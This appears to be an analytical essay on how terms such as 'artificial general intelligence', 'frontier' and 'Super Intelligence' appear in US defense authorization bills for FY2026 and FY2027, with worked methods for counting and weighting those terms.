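Semafor's Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption for AI companies in the defense legislation earlier in the year. The exemption is very probably Banks and Schiff's, since the article pictures both senators and the logo of Anthropic's Claude. The headline, however, uses the verb "sought". Both verbs could be accurate if Senate leaders agreed to include the exemption in a package that the Senate never voted on. In that case, the exemption would have been a private agreement among a few senators, and a published amendment would be the best surviving record of what they may have agreed to.

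The Senate had not passed its version of the bill by mid-October, so there was no Senate-passed text that could contain the exemption. Negotiators could still include it in the final text, since some AI provisions entered the FY2026 act without having been in either chamber's draft.

They would face opposition from the executive branch. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. "Moat-digging" is business slang for keeping rivals out, and the administration's suspicion is understandable, since an agreement to slow down favors the companies already ahead. In Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson also questions the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and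 antitrust exemptions at the same time.

Semafor calls the exemption "narrow", while Law360 calls it "broad". The companies may have asked for more than Banks and Schiff offered. But either word could describe the amendment itself, because it lets competitors agree to limit almost any stage of AI development, but only for one purpose.

If the final act lacks the exemption, the negotiators' list of provisions not adopted may not mention it, just as such a list would not have recorded the 2025 attempt to preempt state AI laws. Without a Senate-passed bill, the negotiators would presumably work from the committee's text, which does not include the amendment that senators filed a month after the committee finished.

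### Requests from outside Congress

Some of the wording in these bills came from outside Congress. In March 2026, With Honor Action, a group that supports military veterans in Congress, asked lawmakers to use the defense bill to add AGI to the list of subjects covered by the Pentagon's yearly report on China's military power and to the list of duties of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer.

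Requests of this sort are hard to trace because a successful one adds a phrase to an existing statute, usually without changing the heading. No heading in the first eleven titles of H.R. 8800, as the committee reported it, mentions AGI, but a successful request might not have changed any of them. Sections 1243 and 1244 concern public reporting on China, but they cover Chinese military companies operating in the United States, not the report on China's armed forces. Settling the question requires applying the changes in each version of each bill to the two lists in current law and checking whether the phrase appears. It is not yet clear that it does in any version.

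Finding the term would not prove that With Honor had put it there, because a drafter could also have taken it from section 1535 or Banks's March letter.

A more common word is even harder to trace to a source. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urges lawmakers to include "robust guardrails" in the FY2027 act. If the act uses the word "guardrails", it may not have come from the think tank, because Senator Rounds's AGI bill already included "ethical and policy guardrails" in July 2025. Longer and more unusual phrases are better evidence, especially if the texts also share a mistake, as Rounds's bill and section 1535 do.

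Published requests are still worth collecting because they record what a group wanted before anyone knew the result. POGO has reviewed its own recommendations for the FY2027 act and reported where each stands. Readers can at least use such an account to identify which passages to check.

How far such checking can go depends largely on the chamber. A phrase in H.R. 8800 may have been in the drafts that Rogers and Smith released on May 26, been added at the June 4 markup, or come from a July floor amendment with a named sponsor. The Rules Committee's report, H.Rept. 119-755, lists the 320 amendments that members were allowed to offer, and the texts that the armed services committee posted show which ones the House adopted. If Representative Harrigan's proposal for an AGI Preparedness Initiative is in the report but not in the adopted texts, the House had the opportunity to adopt Harrigan's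 wording and did not.

The full text of S. 4784 became public on June 15. A phrase in it may have come from Wicker's staff, a senator at a closed meeting, the Pentagon or a group like With Honor. Unless one of them releases a draft, the phrase can be attributed only to "the Senate committee's bill".

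## Counting AI terms across versions and years

Anyone can count how often a phrase appears in S. 4784, even though outsiders may never learn who put it there. Journalists, contractors and universities have published such counts for AI, usually as evidence that Congress is paying the subject more attention. Counts are fairly good evidence of attention but much weaker evidence of how Congress understands AI, and the totals often depend on choices that the person counting does not mention.

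### The case for counting

A count's main advantage is that other people can repeat it. Two people who search the same file for the same phrase should get the same number, even if one expects AGI within three years and the other thinks it will never arrive. Their summaries of the file would probably differ, as the published accounts of section 1535 do.

A search also covers more text than most people will read closely. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the compromise text of the FY2023 act ran to 4,408 pages. In the same account, CSET quotes Alexandra Seymour, a former Defense Department official, who noticed the phrase "accelerate the adoption" many times while looking through the text. That impression is probably right, but a search would show how many times the phrase appears and whether it was less common the year before.

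Counting is especially useful for showing that a term is absent. Summaries suggest that no major FY2025 provision used "frontier" or "artificial general intelligence", but only a search of the act and both committee reports would show whether either term appeared anywhere in them.

A somewhat inaccurate count can still show a trend. If every year's act contains about ten irrelevant hits, each total will be about ten too high, but the totals will still rise and fall with real use of the term. This works only if the errors stay about the same from year to year, and in defense bills they often change.

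### A procedure that others can repeat

Someone who wants a count to persuade a skeptic should do the following:

1. Write down the terms and their variants before searching. The list should include full names and abbreviations, and spellings with and without hyphens, such as "general-purpose" and "general purpose". Short abbreviations need a whole-word search, because the letters "AI" also occur in a heading such as "AIRCRAFT".
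2. Count bills, enacted acts, committee reports and explanatory statements separately, and record which version of each bill the count covers.
3. Remove text that repeats a term for formal reasons, such as tables of contents, headings, definitions and the names of offices.
4. Divide the number of hits by the number of words. Multiplying the result by 1,000 gives a rate per 1,000 words, which allows a fair comparison between long and short documents.
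5. Read every remaining hit and note what the sentence does with the term.
6. Publish the list of hits along with the total, so that others can check the decisions.

The first step matters because it is tempting to add a term after seeing that it produces a striking result. The fifth step takes the most time and brings back some of the personal judgment that counting was supposed to avoid.

Researchers in content analysis, the systematic sorting of texts into categories, commonly deal with that problem by having two people classify the same passages separately. They then measure how well the two agree. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

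κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers sort 100 hits into those about ordinary AI and those about AI more capable than any that exists, and they agree on 90. If each reader puts 80 hits in the "ordinary" group, they would agree on about 68 by chance, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is then (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, which is respectable but less impressive than 90 percent agreement suggests.

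### Section 1535 and S. 2604

Section 1535 and S. 2604, the Senate bill with much of the same wording, are short enough to count the AI terms by hand. The adjusted counts in the table below leave out the long title, headings, definitions, the name of the new committee and the title of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer.

| Phrase | S. 2604, all hits | S. 2604, adjusted | Section 1535, all hits | Section 1535, adjusted |
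|---|---|---|---|---|
| "artificial general intelligence" | 11 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| "AGI" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "frontier" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "advanced artificial intelligence" | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| "advanced or general purpose artificial intelligence" | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| "artificial intelligence", including the two rows above | 4 | 1 | 21 | 17 |

The raw count of "artificial general intelligence" falls from 11 in the U.S. Senate's bill to 4 in the enacted section, a drop of nearly two thirds. The adjustment excludes four of the bill's hits, which are in its long title, its heading, the committee's name and the definition, so the adjusted count falls from 7 to 4. The enacted section is also longer, at roughly 800 words against 600. Per 1,000 words, the adjusted count falls from about 12 to 5, so the drop looks large again.

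The drafters of section 1535 often wrote "advanced" or "advanced or general purpose" where S. 2604 has "artificial general intelligence", so a count that omits these phrases makes the final text look less concerned with very capable AI. If the term list includes them as well as "frontier", the adjusted total rises from 8 in S. 2604 to 13 in section 1535, and the rate rises from about 13 to 16 per 1,000 words. Both counts are accurate, and which one to prefer depends on whether "advanced AI" counts as a new way of talking about AI. One can reasonably argue that it doesn't, since the FY2025 act already used the phrase.

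As the last row of the table shows, a search for "artificial intelligence" misses "artificial general intelligence" because "general" interrupts the phrase. S. 2604 is entirely about AGI but has only one adjusted hit for "artificial intelligence", so a researcher who ranked documents by that phrase would put the bill near the bottom.

A search for the abbreviation "AGI" would miss both texts. Converting a web version of S. 2604 to plain text can also introduce errors. It can repeat a line, which raises the raw count from 11 to 12, or run words together, so that a whole-word search misses some hits.

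A count also weights all four hits in section 1535 equally, although AGI is central to only one of the duties that mention it.

### Published counts

The best-known counts come from the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Stanford HAI, 2025) counts 136 mentions of AI in the committee reports of the 118th Congress (2023 and 2024). That was the highest figure in a series going back to 2001, and 83.8 percent higher than in the previous Congress, which implies about 74 mentions in 2021 and 2022.

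The researchers searched Congress.gov, the official website for legislation, for "artificial intelligence" and limited the results to committee reports. Because such a search returns a list of documents, the 136 "mentions" are probably 136 reports, each counted once however often it uses the phrase. If so, the count is good evidence that AI came up in the work of more committees, but almost no evidence about defense bills. The two armed services committees normally file one report each on the yearly defense bill, so they would account for only about four of the 136.

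The same edition counts 221 AI-related bills that members of Congress proposed in 2024, up from 171 in 2023, and four that passed. In a footnote, Stanford HAI warns that its counts of laws may be too low because the NDAA is one bill that absorbs many smaller ones. This is a serious limitation for studying Congress, since the NDAA has been the main vehicle for federal AI law. It would add one to the total whether it had one AI section or twenty.

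Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in place of committee reports, so 136 is the latest figure in the older series. The number of witnesses rose from 5 in 2017 to 18 in 2022, jumped to 131 in 2023, and was 102 in 2025. Hearings on national security and defense drew 74 witnesses between 2017 and 2025, 49 in the House and 25 in the Senate. The jump in 2023 fits the view that ChatGPT did more than any defense act to get Congress's attention. But the count doesn't reflect what witnesses said, so one who called AGI a distraction would count the same as one who expected it next year.

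The two editions also show how a change in method can look like a change in lawmaking. The 2025 edition reports 27 AI-related US laws from 2016 to 2024, while the 2026 edition reports 25 from 2016 to 2025. The total is lower for the longer period because the researchers switched to a different data source, and they warn readers that the numbers may not match. Plotting both figures on one chart would wrongly suggest that Congress had repealed some of the laws.

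Published counts for the defense acts themselves are scattered and informal. In *4 Key Takeaways from the Passage of the National Defense Authorization Act*, SparkCognition Government Systems, a company that hoped to sell AI to the military, counts 59 mentions of artificial intelligence in the FY2022 act. CSET reports at least 135 explicit references to AI in the FY2023 text. Taken alone, these figures suggest that Congress's interest more than doubled in a year.

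Most of that growth disappears after adjusting for length. The FY2022 bill ran to 2,165 pages, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022* (2022). Mentions per 100 pages rose from about 2.7 in that bill to 3.1 in FY2023, or roughly 12 percent. Even this rise is uncertain, because different people did the counting and only one of them may have included the abbreviation "AI".

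Pages are also a poor unit of length because they vary with formatting, a problem that counting words avoids. Kraus's figure for the FY2026 act is 1,259 pages, less than a third of the FY2023 total. The act is unlikely to have shrunk that much. More likely, one figure comes from a bill with large type and wide margins and the other from a more compact printing.

Other analysts count provisions instead of words. GovWin IQ found nearly three times as many AI-related measures in the FY2026 act as in the FY2025 act, and Basumallik and colleagues put the FY2026 total at nearly two dozen. If both used the same rule for what counts as an AI provision, the FY2025 act had about eight. But they may have used different rules, and the choice of rule greatly affects the count. ETO's list of AI provisions in the FY2025 act includes a section on the software architecture of unmanned ships, along with sections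 on biotechnology, office workflows and financial audits. An analyst who treats unmanned ships as separate from AI would count fewer provisions.

Counting provisions rather than words keeps a section that repeats "artificial intelligence" twenty times from inflating the total, but it still gives a ban and a pilot program equal weight.

### The counts that are still missing

To find out whether the newer terms spread between FY2019 and FY2027, a researcher would ideally have the same count for every act and every armed services committee report in that period. Published figures and the text of section 1535 provide only a few of these counts.

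| Fiscal year | "Artificial intelligence" in the act | "Frontier" and "artificial general intelligence" in the act | The same two terms in the committee reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2021 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2022 | 59, by a contractor's count | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2023 | At least 135 references to AI, in the compromise text | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2024 and 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
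| 2026 | At least 21, all in section 1535 | At least 1 and 4, all in section 1535 | Unknown |
| 2027 | No act yet | No act yet | Unknown; neither is in the House cyber subcommittee's draft report language |

An unknown cell doesn't mean a count of zero, so the table doesn't show that the term AGI first appeared in a defense act in FY2026, though it probably did.

Filling the table would require searching at most 72 public documents, eight for each of nine years. A full set for one year consists of each chamber's bill as reported and as passed, the enacted act, two committee reports and an explanatory statement. A careful person could search them all in a few days, though reading every hit for a term as common as "artificial intelligence" would take much longer.

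For FY2027, the researcher would also have to track versions. Of the two bills Cooper and Burke compared, only the House's includes floor amendments, so a higher count there might mean only that more people could add to it.

### False hits and misleading totals

In tax law, AGI normally stands for adjusted gross income, a person's income after certain deductions, so a search of all congressional bills for the abbreviation will return a great many about tax credits. Limiting the search to defense documents helps, but naval writers also use AGI for a class of ship that collects intelligence. Since section 1535 always spells out "artificial general intelligence", a search of defense documents for "AGI" alone could return references to these ships but not the statute.

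Other terms have similar problems. "Frontier" can refer to a border region or to the Department of Energy's Frontier supercomputer, and defense acts cover parts of that department. In health legislation, "AI/AN" means American Indian and Alaska Native. A program that only reports totals will count these uses, although a reader could rule them out at a glance.

Job titles are harder to handle because they do refer to AI. The Pentagon created the post of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer in 2022. Every time Congress gives this officer a task, the title adds a hit for "artificial intelligence", even if the task concerns data or accounting software. Some of the apparent growth between the FY2022 and FY2023 acts may come from this title, although the name of the older Joint Artificial Intelligence Center would have added hits to earlier acts too.

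One section can also account for most uses of a rare term. All four known uses of "artificial general intelligence" in the FY2026 act are in section 1535, which fills a page or two of more than a thousand. If S. 2604 had become law with its wording intact, the total would have been 11, or 7 after the adjustment, with no change to the rest of the act. The number of sections that use a term is therefore worth reporting alongside the number of uses. Four uses in four sections, written by different subcommittees, would be much better evidence that the idea had spread through Congress.

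Counts miss ideas that drafters express in different words, as Senators Banks and Schiff did in their antitrust amendment. Adding terms such as "deceptive" or "shut down" to the list would catch the amendment, but also passages about fraud and closed military bases. At some point, reading the sections on AI is easier than continuing to improve the search.

### The "Super Intelligence" order

The most disruptive change to the vocabulary came from an order President Trump signed on September 29, 2026. The order, published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), tells federal departments and agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order's purpose as replacing that term. The replacement, "Super Intelligence" or "SI", applies to everything agencies used to call AI, including ordinary software.

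Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for privacy professionals, notes that the order leaves existing legal definitions as they were for now. The definition of AI in section 238(g) of the FY2019 act is therefore still in force under its old name. The order may lead to a new definition, since it gave the President's science adviser 60 days to draft one, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. That period ended on November 28. Congress would have to enact the adviser's definition before it could replace section 238(g).

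Giella (2026) reported on December 6, in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, that some agencies were still writing "AI", even though Trump had called people who don't use the new term "the enemy". Two agencies may therefore use different terms for the same chatbot in the same week.

Before the order, "superintelligence" usually meant a hypothetical intellect well beyond any human's, and Giella notes that AI developers still use it in roughly that sense. Senator Banks evidently meant the older sense in March 2026, when he asked how Chinese officials think about AGI and superintelligence. A Pentagon document from November might use the same word for a program that sorts invoices. Someone who searched executive branch documents from 2025 to 2027 would probably find "superintelligence" used far more over time and "artificial intelligence" less, and might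 conclude that officials had begun to expect machines smarter than people.

Congress does not have to follow the order, but the new term can still enter its documents. From 2027, many of the administration's draft provisions may use "Super Intelligence", and committee reports will quote the names of any programs that include it. The public report due in January under section 1535 may also use the term. If it does, readers will have to check each time whether the term means AI in general or the advanced systems that section 1535 is about.

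Researchers can treat September 29, 2026 as a break in the series and put counts from before and after that date in separate columns. The list of variants should include "super intelligence", "superintelligence" and "SI". Searches for "SI" will produce false matches in intelligence documents, where the abbreviation has long marked secret information from intercepted communications.

The FY2026 act and both chambers' main bills for FY2027 predate the order, so it cannot have affected their wording. If the final FY2027 act uses "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, someone must have added the term after September, and the administration would be the most likely source.

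### A tally weighted by binding force

A simple count gives an amendment that nobody has voted on the same value as a statute. Giving provisions different weights is one way to correct this. The weighted share of provisions with some feature, such as the use of a newer term, is:

share = (sum of the weights of provisions with the feature) / (sum of all the weights)

One possible scale gives 10 points to an enacted rule that restricts what officials may do and 6 to an enacted duty to plan or report. Directive report language gets 3 because officials usually follow it. A provision that passed one chamber but did not become law gets 1, and an amendment that was only filed gets 0. The table applies this scale to five provisions.

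| Provision | Status | Weight | Uses "frontier" or "artificial general intelligence"? | Mainly about very capable AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532, the ban on DeepSeek and other foreign AI | Enacted restriction | 10 | No | No |
| Section 1535, the steering committee | Enacted planning duty | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Senate Intelligence Committee's request for assessments of AI exports | Directive report language | 3 | Yes | Yes |
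| GAIN AI Act, the rule on chip sales | Senate passed it, negotiators dropped it | 1 | No | No |
| Banks and Schiff's antitrust exemption | Filed amendment | 0 | No | Yes |

The weights add up to 20. The two provisions that use a newer term have 9 of those points, or 45 percent, compared with 40 percent when all five provisions count equally. The difference is larger for subject matter. Three of the five provisions, or 60 percent, are mainly about very capable AI, but their weighted share is only 45 percent because the antitrust exemption has a weight of zero.

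These five provisions illustrate the method and are not a fair sample of what Congress has written about AI. Including sections 1533 and 1534, on assessing models and on sandboxes, would add 12 points but no newer terms, lowering the weighted share for vocabulary from 45 to 28 percent.

The choice of weights matters almost as much. A lawyer might object that sections 1532 and 1535 are equally binding and should both get 10 points, which would raise the share for newer terms to 54 percent. A skeptic of committees might give section 1535 only 3 points because meetings and a report change very little, which would lower the share to 35 percent. Neither position is unreasonable. The law distinguishes between binding and nonbinding text, but it doesn't specify how much more weight a ban should get than a briefing.

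Some entries in the table are also debatable. The Senate Intelligence Committee uses "frontier" in its reasons for its export request but not in the instruction itself, so a stricter reader might mark the request "No", which would lower the share to 30 percent.

A more basic objection is that a tally meant to show how members of Congress see AI should not be weighted by binding force. The antitrust amendment expresses the fear that AI will escape human control more clearly than any other text in the table, but it gets no points. The ban on DeepSeek gets the most, though its wording shows little about how its drafters thought AI would develop. A study of framing might do better to give extra weight to texts with named authors and stated reasons, which would nearly reverse the order. A tally weighted by binding force measures how much legal obligation Congress has attached to an idea, and it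 should be labeled that way.

A simple count is also a weighted tally, with every weight set to 1, and that choice is harder to defend than most of the alternatives. A researcher who wants a single number can at least choose the weights before looking at the results and show how the answer changes under two or three other scales. In most cases it would be better to give separate totals for enacted text, report language and dropped provisions, and let readers decide how much weight to give each.

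Weighted tallies can also change when nobody has changed their mind. The Senate Intelligence Committee's request for export assessments is also in section 709 of its FY2027 bill. If Congress enacts that section, the item will become a statutory duty and its weight will rise from 3 to 6, raising the share of the tally concerned with very capable AI from 45 to 52 percent. But if the enacted wording lists products and leaves out "frontier", the share that uses the newer terms will fall to 26 percent. The two measures would then move in opposite directions, although the senators on the committee had held the same view of AI exports since at least August.
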